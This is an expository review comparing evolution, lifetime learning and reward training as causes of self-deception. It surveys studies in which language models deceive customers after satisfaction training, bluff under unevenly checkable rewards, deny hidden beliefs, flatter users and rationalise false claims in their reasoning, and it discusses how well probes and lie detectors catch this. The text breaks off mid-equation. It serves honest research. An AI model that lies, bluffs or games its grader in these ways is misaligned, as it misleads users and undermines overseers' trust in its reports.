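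Agents evolved a higher learning rate for bad outcomes when the safer option was better, and nearly always evolved a higher rate for good outcomes when the riskier option was better. Other simulations gave each agent four different tasks over its lifetime. The average agent then evolved a positivity bias as long as at least one task rewarded risk, even with an added inherited tendency to repeat choices. Although each agent inherited only one pair of learning rates, it could still learn to take risks in one task and avoid them in another.

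In both simulations, the bias evolved because it led to better choices, not because hope is pleasant. A third model is closer to wishful thinking. In *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) simulated a game in which two players alternately choose to take or pass. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles at every step. A player who takes ends the game and gets the larger share.

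On the last turn, a player earns more by taking the pot, so the other player should take it one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies back to the first move. Two perfectly rational and selfish players would therefore end the game immediately with almost nothing, but real people usually keep playing. The simulated players thought only a few steps ahead and made errors. Some made random errors, some were biased towards expecting the game to end early, and others were biased towards expecting it to continue to the larger pots.

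The hopeful players did best. At the error rate that best matched one set of human results, they took over the whole population once selection was strong. At the lower error rate that matched another set, they made up more than 60% of the population. The perfectly rational strategy did not take over in either case. Longer games helped the hopeful players because more was at stake at the end. When errors were too frequent, it was better not to reason about the other player.

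The paper supports a genetic explanation less than its title suggests. In its model, a strategy spreads when players imitate others who are earning more. That could represent genetic selection, but it also fits someone who becomes more trusting after noticing that her trusting colleagues do well.

Every simulation of this kind has the same problem. Selection keeps whatever produces more offspring and learning keeps whatever earns more reward, so if a simulation uses reward to measure offspring, as these do, both will tend to arrive at the same bias. Showing that optimism increases reward is therefore evidence that either process could have produced it, but doesn't show which one did.

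### The same asymmetry in neural networks

Neural networks have no genes, so we can use them to test whether another process can produce the bias. For *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024), Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues gave Claude v1.3, a language model Anthropic released in 2023, the same kind of choice task that people had done. The prompt described four casinos with two slot machines each, listed what every earlier play had paid, and asked which machine to choose next. The model's weights didn't change, so anything it learned came from the list in the prompt.

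Across 50 simulated sessions, the model's best-fitting learning rates were 0.87 for outcomes better than expected and 0.10 for outcomes worse than expected. Lefebvre and colleagues' first group of human participants averaged 0.36 and 0.22. A learner with rates like the model's would on average value a machine that pays a quarter of the time as if it paid about three-quarters of the time.

The finer details also matched the human results. When the prompt included the outcome of the rejected machine, the model learned more about that machine from bad results than from good ones. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt described a play as someone else's.

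The model may have picked up human habits from human writing. To test whether the bias can arise without human text, Schubert and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, using the same general design as a language model but no text. Each network played thousands of short games, each with new odds. After each round of games, gradient training adjusted the network's weights to earn more reward. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the networks on the original tasks. The networks earned more than either people or Claude and showed all the same asymmetries.

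So gradient training for reward can produce this pattern without genes or human examples. It isn't clear that the pattern is a mistake, though, because these networks had learned something close to the best possible strategy for games with fixed odds. A good player who has seen a machine win many times should hardly react to one more loss, and that might look like optimism when fitted with a simple model that has two fixed learning rates.

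Habit could also be responsible, as in the human experiments. Schubert and colleagues didn't include it in their models, although they acknowledge that some other process might explain the learning rates. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) give a reason to take habit seriously in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*. They had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model play a space explorer who looks for gold on planet X or planet Y. Their study is the closest to a replication on later models, although developers have since replaced these too.

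Even when both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models settled on one of them. In 90% to 97% of runs with the least random settings, they chose the same planet on at least 80% of trials. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only about 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after about 9%. People given the same odds divided their choices about evenly on average.

A learner that ignores losses would behave like this, but so would one that repeats its earlier choices. Wang and colleagues fitted a single learning rate for good and bad outcomes, so their results can't distinguish the two. They also found that the models nearly always started with planet X, a preference unrelated to reward. Some of Claude's apparent optimism may therefore have been a tendency to repeat choices.

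More recent models differ in how optimistic their judgements are. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether 16 models rated good outcomes as too likely, using 60 scenarios, each in two opposite versions. Fourteen leaned towards optimism, while Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet leaned towards pessimism. Further training to make the models behave as their developers wanted reduced the bias in all five pairs of Qwen models and increased optimism in all four pairs of Llama models. Although the test measured forecasts rather than learning from wins and losses, it shows that a bias of this kind can depend heavily on how a system was trained.

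### What genes could set and what experience could add

The most plausible answer is that the bias is partly inherited and partly learned. Genes would shape the reward system, including how strongly people respond to good and bad surprises, and experience would determine what they end up believing. Homma and Takezawa call this "learning under innate constraints". Their agents inherited their two learning rates and a number for how randomly they chose, and learned everything else.

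Suppose identical twins inherit a learning rate three times as high for good surprises as for bad ones. One sells insurance by telephone and makes a sale on 20% of her calls. The other works in a shop where 80% of the customers she serves buy something. By the formula for resting estimates, the first will come to expect a sale on 43% of her calls, and the second will come to expect one from 92% of her customers. Both are too hopeful because of the learning rates they inherited, but they learned their specific expectations from experience at work.

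Looking away from bad news could work similarly. Genes might affect how much the news hurts to read, and how well the brain connects a late fee with something the person did weeks earlier. But genes can't supply the specific habit of putting letters from a card company in a drawer. A person has to discover that for himself, and someone with the same genes and an automatic payment might never do so.

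Learned and inherited bias aren't entirely separate. If threat can remove the asymmetry within minutes, people don't inherit a fixed pair of learning rates. They may inherit a range of rates and some way of adjusting them within that range, and experience may affect how they adjust. Schubert and colleagues' networks show that reward can shape a learning rule as well as the beliefs it produces, and nothing rules out the same happening in a person over twenty or thirty years.

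Twin studies could help measure how much of the asymmetry is inherited. If genes set it, identical twins should be much more alike in it than fraternal twins. An experiment could measure the learned part by penalizing optimism in half the participants every day for several weeks, then testing everyone on an unrelated subject. If the trained group were more realistic only about the original task, they would have learned a better belief, as the people with the answer key did. If they also responded more evenly to good and bad news about their health or talents, reward would have changed the bias itself.

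## What reward training does to the claims and internal beliefs of language models

The language model that overweighted its wins at the casino did so within a single prompt, while its parameters stayed fixed. Reward training changes the parameters, so it might change what a model believes as well as what it says. Suppose developers reward a shopping assistant for pleasing customers, and customers are happiest to hear that the cheapest television has the screen they want, though it doesn't. The assistant could represent the screen accurately and make the false claim anyway, which would be lying. It could come to represent the screen as the one the customer wants, which would be much closer to self-deception. Or it could make the claim without using its information about the screen.

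A customer couldn't tell whether reward training had changed a model's internal beliefs or only its claims. Researchers have a better chance of telling than they do with people, because they can keep a copy of the model from before training, ask both versions the same questions, and record the internal activity of each.

### Estimating what a model believes

One way to measure a model's belief is to ask a multiple-choice question, such as whether the television has an OLED screen, and read the probability the model assigns to each answer before it produces one. If "yes" gets 0.2, the researcher treats 0.2 as the model's degree of belief that the screen is OLED. This can reveal doubts that don't appear in the model's text, but it is still the probability of an output, so reward training could raise it without changing anything else the model has learned about televisions.

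The answer may also depend on the setting. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when a model prompted to play a character asserts something it would deny in a neutral setting, it may be lying, its belief may have changed, or it may be acting without meaning to deceive anyone.

Researchers fit probes on statements they know to be true or false, without relying on the model's answers. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), probes fitted before the later stages of training worked almost as well afterwards, so the same probe can be used to compare a model before and after those stages. But a probe finds whatever best separates the true examples from the false ones, which may not be truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that partly responded to whether a statement was worded positively or negatively.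 According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes are likely to capture a mixture of fact and widely accepted human belief, and it is unclear whether the model itself uses the information they detect.

Researchers can also test whether a model relies on a claim, much as the businesswoman's loan suggested that she believed in her recovery. One test is to write the claim into the model's side of a conversation, object that many experts disagree, and see whether the model defends it. Another is to ask a question whose answer depends on the claim.

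A model trained to say false things may not be lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, note that a model trained to call the sky green might come to believe it, or might have learned to say so automatically. They examined seven families of models built by other researchers and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They therefore trained 13 models that reasoned from a hidden belief and denied it when asked. One assumed that the user was a woman, used feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into French, and then claimed to have no information about the user's gender.

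Lie detectors that used internal activity or answer probabilities were typically 81% to 85% accurate when a prompt had told an ordinary model to lie. On the 13 trained models, their accuracy was only 50% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Another language model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 82%, partly because Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief. These methods can't yet establish with confidence what a particular model believes. Comparing a model with an earlier version is less demanding, though, because an error that affects both versions equally won't look like a change.

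### A shopping assistant trained to please

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants much like the one selling televisions. A customer saw the prices of three products and asked about a particular feature. The assistant also had private information about the cheapest product, which confirmed that it had the feature, ruled the feature out or didn't mention it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which one model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that this product had the feature, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

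| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed it before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

An older model, Llama-2-7b, changed in a similar way. Before training, when a customer insisted on an OLED television, it replied that two of the sets had no specified panel type and the third wasn't OLED. After training, it said that the first two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours. The customer would probably conclude that these two were OLED, although the model never said so.

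Liang and colleagues estimated the models' beliefs from answer probabilities and found that these changed much less than the claims. The assistants now claimed features that they still rated as unlikely. To measure this, the researchers used an index of indifference to truth, which they call the Bullshit Index after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of speech that disregards truth:

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

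Suppose an assistant gives five televisions a 90% chance of having a feature and another five a 10% chance. If it claims the feature for only the first five, the correlation between its beliefs and its claims is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for four of the other five, the correlation falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. A liar that claimed the feature for only the second five would have a correlation of −1, but its index would also be 0, because its claims would depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest assistant's, though in reverse.

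Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). This counts against self-deception, because if the assistant had come to believe its own sales talk, its claims would have matched its beliefs and the index would have stayed low.

False claims rose somewhat more where the information was missing than where it was bad. Engelmann and colleagues similarly found more wishful thinking when patterns were hard to tell apart, but their participants had a reason to report what they saw, whereas the assistants had a reason to say yes. The reward also applied to conversations with customers, while the belief test was a multiple-choice question. The assistants may have learned a way of selling that they dropped when the question looked like a test. If so, it is hard to say which answer reflected their belief.

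### When a bluff pays better than an attempt

Developers often reward answers that a program can check, which should make it harder for a model to earn reward just by being persuasive. But some answers are easier to check than others. For example, tests can prove that software has a bug, but not that it has none, however many it passes.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when rewards of this kind teach a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, a model had to judge whether a short program was correct. The answer "correct" paid b without any check. The answer "buggy" paid r if the model also supplied an input on which the program failed, and nothing otherwise. On a buggy program, the bluff "correct" therefore always pays b. An honest attempt pays r only when the input works, which happens with probability p, so it pays p × r on average. Honesty should survive if:

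p × r / b > 1

Suppose b is 0.3 and p is 0.7. If r is 0.4, an honest attempt earns 0.28 on average, and the ratio is 0.93. In a group of four bluffs and four attempts, the average reward is 0.29. Bluffs earn 0.01 more than this on average and attempts earn 0.01 less, so on balance training makes bluffs slightly more likely and attempts slightly less likely. If r is 0.5, an attempt earns 0.35, the ratio is 1.17, and training favours honesty. The calculation doesn't depend on what the model believes about the program.

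Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold mostly on logic puzzles, in which the model had to determine whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. They also tested it on programs and on school mathematics with the option of answering "I don't know". They defined collapse as 20% or fewer honest answers. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, while those that started well below 1 generally did.

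When the ratio was just below 1, the outcome depended on how quickly the model improved. In four runs of a logic-puzzle model at a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest answers fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Practice had raised p from 0.77 to about 0.87, which took the ratio past 1. In four comparison runs, the researchers rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, so the model gained nothing by improving, and honesty collapsed in all four.

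The full condition for a training step to increase honesty has another term:

p × r / b > 1 + κ

The term p gives more weight to problems on which the model's answers still vary. The term κ is the effect of training on programs that really are correct, which also makes the answer "correct" more likely. This effect shrinks as the model learns to judge those programs correctly, so a run with a ratio just above 1 can become less honest before it recovers. Too large a reward for "buggy" also does harm. At a ratio of 3, both models that judged programs ended up calling about half of the correct ones buggy.

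Before reward training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to one of the logic-puzzle models, and it was 99% accurate. They applied it unchanged to ten versions that had collapsed into saying "it follows" almost every time. Given one puzzle whose conclusion followed and one whose conclusion didn't, the probe still scored the first higher 92% to 99% of the time. The collapsed models evidently still had the information they needed to answer honestly.

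But the scores had moved towards the rewarded answer. With its original cutoff, the probe classed 55% to 98% of the puzzles with invalid conclusions as valid. Bottman and Oblomkov call the collapse bluffing, because the model still distinguishes the two kinds of puzzle. This seems the better interpretation, but the shift in scores leaves some doubt. The probe reads activity at the end of the question, just before the verdict, so it may partly detect the answer the model is about to give. Or the model may now lean towards accepting every conclusion while still finding some more doubtful than others.

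These models had at most 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading systems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) studied versions saved early and late in reward training from the line of OpenAI's o3, a much more capable model. Further training taught some copies of each version that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty, and taught other copies the reverse. The early version broke promises in 40% of cases under one arrangement and 24% under the other. The late version responded much more strongly to the grader's preference, and broke promises in only 9% of cases when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The late version probably still kept track of the truth, since it became more truthful when it expected truth to score well.

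### Training that moves the internal reading

Other kinds of training can change a probe's readings. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*) trained models to play historical figures such as Darwin, then tested false statements the figure would have accepted, such as that an invisible ether transmits light. They scaled the probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also tested models with "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model broadly malicious. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

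| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

For the misaligned model, the shift was measured on false statements about historical atrocities, while the other two results cover a wider range of claims. After training on 300 answers, the model could play its character convincingly, but the probe reading hardly changed. Character training went further. The researchers wrote a short description of the character's outlook, trained the model to prefer answers in character over its ordinary ones, and then trained it on self-descriptions written as that character.

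None of this was reward training in the usual sense, although training a model to prefer some answers over others comes close. The results show that training can change more than a model's wording. They also suggest that training is more likely to change a belief when it changes the model's whole outlook than when it teaches the model to play a part.

Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users or flatters them too readily, may be a more ordinary way for this to happen. Many researchers blame it on training for human approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that a model that gives up a correct answer may be treating the user's opinion as evidence and giving it too much weight, rather than knowingly saying what the user wants to hear. In its experiments, models adopted a suggested answer more often when the prompt described the source as more accurate. On this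 account, the model changes its mind during the conversation, and reward training might have taught it to be too easily persuaded.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that agreement with a user's wrong answer builds up as a model reasons. In one model with 8 billion weights, this shift was much easier to detect in the internal activity than in the text. The model's belief may have been changing, but the researchers suspect that it was suppressing the correct answer, which would be closer to withholding a belief than changing it.

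### Agents that argue their doubts away

The behaviour that looks most like human self-deception appears in models' written reasoning. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company in which AI agents divided up work for employees who were away. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, had privately refused to work with a colleague, Bob, after repeated harassment, but one of them had to work with him. Neither was well prepared for the only other job, and their agents had instructions to keep private matters private. An agent that wanted the other job therefore had no honest reason it could share, but other agents kept asking for a concrete one.

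Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 41 made false claims, usually that their employee was well suited to the other job or had a scheduling conflict. Twenty of the 41 first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. Eighteen of those 20 then argued the doubt away, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. For example, Carol's agent observed that calling her a strong candidate would contradict the evidence, but later concluded that doing so was "not a lie". Most of the false claims started from something true, such as real past work, and only eight were entirely invented. This fits Hutmacher and colleagues' point that people need some justification for a convenient belief.

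In a further test, the researchers instructed the agents never to lie. About 30 in 100 made false claims with or without the instruction, but the number that never acknowledged the falsehood rose from 9 to 16 when the instruction was given. The difference is small, but it suggests that forbidding lies can make agents stop acknowledging that a claim is false while they continue to make it.

An agent that notices contrary evidence, explains it away and then reasons from the convenient conclusion comes close to the definition of self-deception. But written reasoning is also an output, and nobody checked whether the agents' internal activity changed when they explained the evidence away. Taraz and colleagues used existing models without training them, so their results can't show that reward caused the habit. Howe and Carroll (2025) provide evidence for that link in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*,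 where they found that reward training can lead a model to justify the rewarded act in its written reasoning.

The bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* also had to assess their own honesty, and the researchers compared their answers with those of an auditor with access to the facts. Agents that had revised their strategies simply to win recognised all their deceptions, so competition alone didn't impair their self-assessment. Among agents instructed to treat ethics as secondary to victory, however, Gemini recognised only 67% of its deceptions and Qwen 70%.

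Even the lower figures may not reflect a change of belief. An agent can know that the price it stated was false and still not count the statement as deception, because it considers bluffing a normal part of bargaining. One agent described its misleading statements this way. Also, only the agents' written strategies had changed, after a single session of bidding, and their weights had stayed the same.

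### Confidence after reward training

Reward training might make a model overconfident in its answers without changing the answers themselves. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Pretraining encourages this by scoring the model's probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that pretrained models are generally well calibrated and that later stages of training make their calibration significantly worse.

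A common reward pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A wild guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this incentive to guess, along with a reward that tries to correct it by making the model state its confidence. A typical version is:

reward = correct − (stated confidence − correct)²

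where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60%, its average penalty is 0.24. If it states 100%, the penalty rises to 0.40. Under the simpler reward, it could state any confidence at no cost.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that rewarding correct answers doesn't produce calibration, which needs its own training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on checkable answers became far too confident in their wrong answers. They also showed mathematically that the weight changes that improve accuracy can conflict with those that improve calibration. When they separated the two goals, the models kept their accuracy and became much less overconfident.

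Adding a reward for calibration may not be enough. A model that reports 95% confidence nearly every time rarely gives a lower figure, so training has few examples of justified doubt to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addressed this by first teaching models to use a wider range of figures, which improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

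The models' answer probabilities also become less reliable, so the overconfidence isn't limited to how they describe themselves. It may still not reflect a change in belief. A model can give an answer a probability of 0.95 because the evidence strongly supports it, or because reward has made that answer a habit. Researchers had the same difficulty with human choices, where repetition can look like unequal learning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* traces much of the overconfidence to how models assess their own answers. This resembles people's tendency to favour evidence for their own choices, but the causes may differ.

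### Rewarding the belief itself

Most of this evidence shows models' reports differing from their beliefs, and the rewards may explain why. The shopping assistants and the bluffing models were rewarded for what they said. Believing it too would not have increased the reward, so training did not directly favor a change in belief.

Reward training might change a model's beliefs if sincerity improved its score. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. Rewarding a model for persuading people might therefore train it to believe whatever it had to argue, as von Hippel and Trivers suggested for human evolution. However, when people compared individual arguments, they tended to rate those that went against the model's own beliefs as higher in quality. The study also did not train models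 to persuade and then check whether their beliefs had changed.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) comes closer to rewarding belief itself. The researchers placed a false fact in a marked part of the prompt and rewarded a model for answering as if it believed the fact, without citing the prompt as its source. A second reward kept its answers unchanged when the false fact was absent. Before the reward stage, they had trained the model on documents. At the lowest of three learning rates in that earlier training, the model showed the false belief only when the fact was in the prompt, while at the two higher rates it also showed the belief without the fact. But the reward depended on signs of belief in the text, which a model that pretended well enough would also produce.

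Reward can also bring stated beliefs closer to the evidence. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) studies agents that state a belief and then give an answer that contradicts it. The researchers rewarded agents for stating the exact probability the evidence supported. An earlier method had rewarded any true claim, even one the agent had no good reason to make. Rewarding stated beliefs that are more hopeful than the evidence supports would directly test whether training can produce motivated belief. Researchers would need to check the result with a probe fitted beforehand and with decisions that earned no reward, since the agent might state a belief it does not hold.

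None of these experiments let a model avoid information, as the man with the unopened bills did. The shopping assistants were given the product information, and the logic puzzles included all the necessary facts and rules. But an agent that does research for a user often decides which documents to open and when to stop. If developers rewarded such an agent for recommendations that pleased the user, it might learn to stop reading as soon as it found something encouraging. A lie detector might not detect this, because the agent would be reporting what it believed. Researchers could test for this behavior by putting bad news in a clearly labelled file and checking whether the agent opens the file less often as training continues.

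## Genetic selection, lifetime learning and gradient training compared

A man who leaves his bills unopened learns the habit because it brings relief. An AI agent could similarly learn from a grader's scores to stop reading at the first good news. Von Hippel and Trivers traced self-deception to genetic selection. In their account, the tendency can spread without anyone learning it, because people who fool themselves leave more children.

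The table compares these processes on the points that matter most for self-deception. The last column describes reward training only, because pretraining scores only predictions.

| | Genetic selection | Lifetime learning | Gradient training for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Synapses, the connections between brain cells | Weights |
| What counts as success | Surviving offspring | Felt reward, such as relief | A grader's score for the output |
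| How finely credit reaches its causes | One total for a whole life | From moment to moment, but delayed costs often go missing | A separate correction for every weight, often from one score per answer |
| Can a belief itself earn reward? | Only through what it makes people do | Yes, if it is pleasant to hold | Usually only through the output |
| Does prediction keep correcting beliefs? | Only within each lifetime | Yes, throughout life | Mostly beforehand, in pretraining |
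| Does fooling an observer pay? | Yes, if it leads to more offspring | Sometimes, but relief needs no observer | Yes, if the grader misses the error |

Genes affect beliefs only indirectly, by influencing how a brain grows and what a person finds pleasant. No gene could store the belief that a particular credit card balance is fine, but synapses can, and so can the weights of a neural network, which store details such as the capital of Australia.

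Selection also assigns credit crudely. If an overconfident woman ten thousand years ago had five surviving children, her confidence may have helped, but so may her good teeth and a run of mild winters. Selection depends only on how many children survived. Gradient training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the training objective. The brain probably falls between the two, since its reward signals arrive within seconds, but researchers still disagree about whether it does anything equivalent to following a gradient.

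Gradient training is closer to lifetime learning on these points, but closer to selection on two others. First, a grader, like selection, can influence a belief only through that belief's effects. A woman waiting to hear about a job can enjoy her hopes without telling anyone, and nothing in ordinary reward training corresponds to that. Second, the grader is an outside observer whom it may be advantageous to fool, much like the listener in von Hippel and Trivers's account.

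Gradient training differs from both genetic selection and lifetime learning in how it involves prediction. The man keeps learning to predict the world while relief shapes his habits, so a declined card can correct him at any time. A language model usually does most of its learning from prediction before reward training starts. Developers sometimes mix text prediction back in, or penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier version. That penalty preserves what the model already believed, whether or not it was true. A false belief that arises during reward training might therefore survive more easily than it would in a person.

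### What dies with each generation

The main argument for the comparison with lifetime learning is that selection passes on very little. Quintin Pope makes this argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which disputes the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable while the methods for keeping them safe stop working. People who expect this often cite human evolution as a precedent. Pope replies that in most species, everything a generation learns is lost when it dies, and selection then slightly changes the mix of genes. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of selection.

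To train an AI system the way evolution works, developers would have to train a learner for a billion steps, delete it, slightly adjust the starting conditions and repeat. Pope mentions a nested training method that did something similar, but its inner learning used only 10 to 40 times as much computing as its outer learning. In ordinary training, each step builds on the one before, as it does in a brain. Pope therefore considers lifetime learning much more informative about AI than evolution, but adds that this is a very low bar.

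The same argument applies to self-deception. Suppose a hunter won a quarrel partly because he had convinced himself that his rival was weak. That belief disappeared when he died, and selection could only favour genes that made such beliefs more likely across thousands of different quarrels. When a model scores well with a false answer, training changes its weights, and the next training step starts from the changed weights.

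Pope also argues that people alive today and their distant ancestors are separate training runs, because people today learned from scratch in a world that already had credit cards. He therefore rejects the idea that evolution trained people in one environment and then released them into another. If that is right, the cause of the man's habit is more likely to lie in his own history of relief and late fees than in life on the savannah.

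Byrnes also prefers the comparison with lifetime learning. Answering CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), he wrote that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, by searching over brain structures and reward functions. On this view, the developer who designs an AI's training corresponds to evolution, and the training corresponds to growing up. Byrnes acknowledges that another school of thought, which he associates with Steven Pinker and with Cosmides and Tooby, gives lifetime learning a smaller role. If that school is right about self-deception, people inherit something closer to a finished habit, and the comparison with genetic selection becomes more useful.

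Another critic of the evolutionary comparison noted that brain research helped inspire image-processing networks and the practice of replaying old experiences during training, but knew of no similar advance in deep learning that came from thinking about evolution. This shows that brains are a good source of designs, but it is weaker evidence about self-deception, because a network can use a brain's method of learning without having anything like relief or dread.

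### Replies to Pope

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit disputes Pope's biology. Animals pass on information in many ways outside their genes, including teaching, imitation, hormones in the womb and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. In some parts of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when a monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing. Kulveit takes this as evidence that imitation can pass on a lot of information, and so doubts that as much learned information was lost between generations as Pope supposes. One reader replied that these channels are far weaker than speech, and that copying an action doesn't reveal why it works.

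Kulveit also describes culture as a separate evolutionary search that runs across many brains at once. This complicates the comparison, because people can learn self-deception without being rewarded for it. A child whose parents never open letters from the bank may copy them long before she has a bank account. Pretraining is a rough counterpart for language models, since human writing contains many excuses and flattering accounts of the writer. A model that argues its doubts away may have learned to do so through reward or from the human writing in its pretraining data.

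The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the claim that evolution provides no evidence. He argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to leave as many descendants as possible, we would find that reassuring about AI, so what actually happened should worry us at least a little. Pope answers that the causes at work in evolution and AI development are arranged so differently that we can learn almost nothing new about one from the outcome of the other. Mowshowitz is right about how evidence works in general, but his objection succeeds only if the two processes share relevant causes. He and Pope were arguing mainly about sudden gains in ability, and the answer could be different for self-deception.

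A better argument for the evolutionary comparison pairs gradient training with evolution, and what a model learns within a single prompt with what a person learns in a lifetime. This pairing fits the small networks that Schubert and colleagues trained. Gradient training shaped them over thousands of games, and they then learned each new game with their weights frozen. The pairing fits a large language model much less well, because its weights, unlike human genes, also hold most of its knowledge of particular facts.

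### When mutation and selection approximate a gradient step

There is also a mathematical argument that selection and gradient training are the same kind of process. Imagine an organism with one gene, whose value can be any number, and suppose that each extra unit of this value raises fitness by 2. In every generation, the parent produces an exact copy and a mutant whose gene is 0.1 higher or lower, with equal chances. Only one of the two survives. The mutant's chance is 50% plus half its advantage in fitness, so it survives 60% of the time if it is higher and 40% if it is lower. The average change per generation is:

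0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.01

If fitness rose by 4 per unit instead, the chances of survival would be 70% and 30%, and the average change would be 0.02. The change in each generation is random, but the average change is proportional to the slope of fitness, as in gradient training.

*Genes did misalignment first* cites Oly Sourbut for a general version of this result. Sourbut's proof makes several assumptions:

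- Fitness depends on the genome in a fixed way.
- The genome is a list of continuous numbers, and its length never changes.
- Mutations are extremely small and equally likely in every direction.
- Only two organisms compete at a time, and nobody mixes genes with a partner.

The result also holds for larger populations if genes eventually mix throughout the population, so it cannot split into separate species. Sourbut accepts that none of the assumptions is wholly true in nature. Changing fitness is especially a problem for a theory of self-deception, because the value of fooling people depends on how good they are at noticing deception.

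In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020), Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks. Repeatedly making tiny random changes to a network's weights and selecting among them is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added. The noise cancels out when averaged over many runs. In their simulations, the correspondence also appeared with random changes of realistic size.

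Critics of Sourbut's proof object that its noise and step sizes differ from those of ordinary gradient training. Sourbut concedes a more serious difficulty, which is that natural selection mostly changes the settings of a learning process, while gradient training changes what the process has learned. Whitelam and colleagues' proof covers selection that acts directly on a network's weights, which would be like people inheriting their parents' memories.

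Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tested how much this matters. Their networks had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Both gradient descent and direct selection on the weights produced networks that kept the pole up for the full 1,000 time steps. In another version, each network first practised by gradient descent, and the researchers then bred from the best performers. The offspring inherited the weights their parents had before practising, with small mutations. After 2,000 generations, the resulting network kept the pole up for about 5 steps, no better than an untrained one.

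On a different task, learning how living things fall into categories, selection did speed up learning. Networks whose ancestors hadn't been selected needed 1,597 passes through the training data, while those bred from good learners for 4,000 generations needed 148. This version is closer to human evolution, and it produced networks that learned the task quickly but couldn't do it before training. If selection worked this way on self-deception, people would be born quick to learn convenient falsehoods but wouldn't believe any yet.

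The journal's reviewers called the evidence incomplete and weren't sure how much the method differed from earlier ones. The networks also got only 5% as much practice as those trained purely by gradient descent, which may be why they balanced poorly. Even the two successful methods produced noticeably different patterns of movement, so processes with similar mathematics can reach different solutions.

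### One equation for competing types and competing answers

Selection and reward training share a simpler piece of mathematics that doesn't depend on mutation. Imagine two strains of bacteria that grow at different rates. A strain's share of the population rises if it grows faster than average and falls if it grows more slowly. Let πₐ be the share of strain a, rₐ its growth rate, and r̄ the average rate across the population. Then:

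dπₐ/dt = πₐ(rₐ − r̄)

Biologists call this the replicator equation. Let πₐ be the probability that a model gives answer a, rₐ the average reward for that answer, and r̄ the model's average reward overall. Under one form of reward training, the probabilities follow exactly the same equation.

The model must choose its answers through a softmax, which turns an adjustable score for each option into a probability. Training must also follow the natural gradient, which measures the size of a change by how much the probabilities change, rather than by how far the scores move, as an ordinary gradient does. The natural gradient changes each score at the rate rₐ − r̄, and the resulting probabilities follow the replicator equation.

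Take a shopping assistant that can answer "yes" or "no" when a customer asks whether a television has a certain screen. It doesn't, but "yes" earns an average reward of 1 and "no" earns 0.5. If the assistant says "yes" 10% of the time, its average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The probability of "yes" therefore rises at a rate of 0.1 × (1 − 0.55) = 0.045. With two options, the equation becomes:

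dπ/dt = π(1 − π) × (difference in reward)

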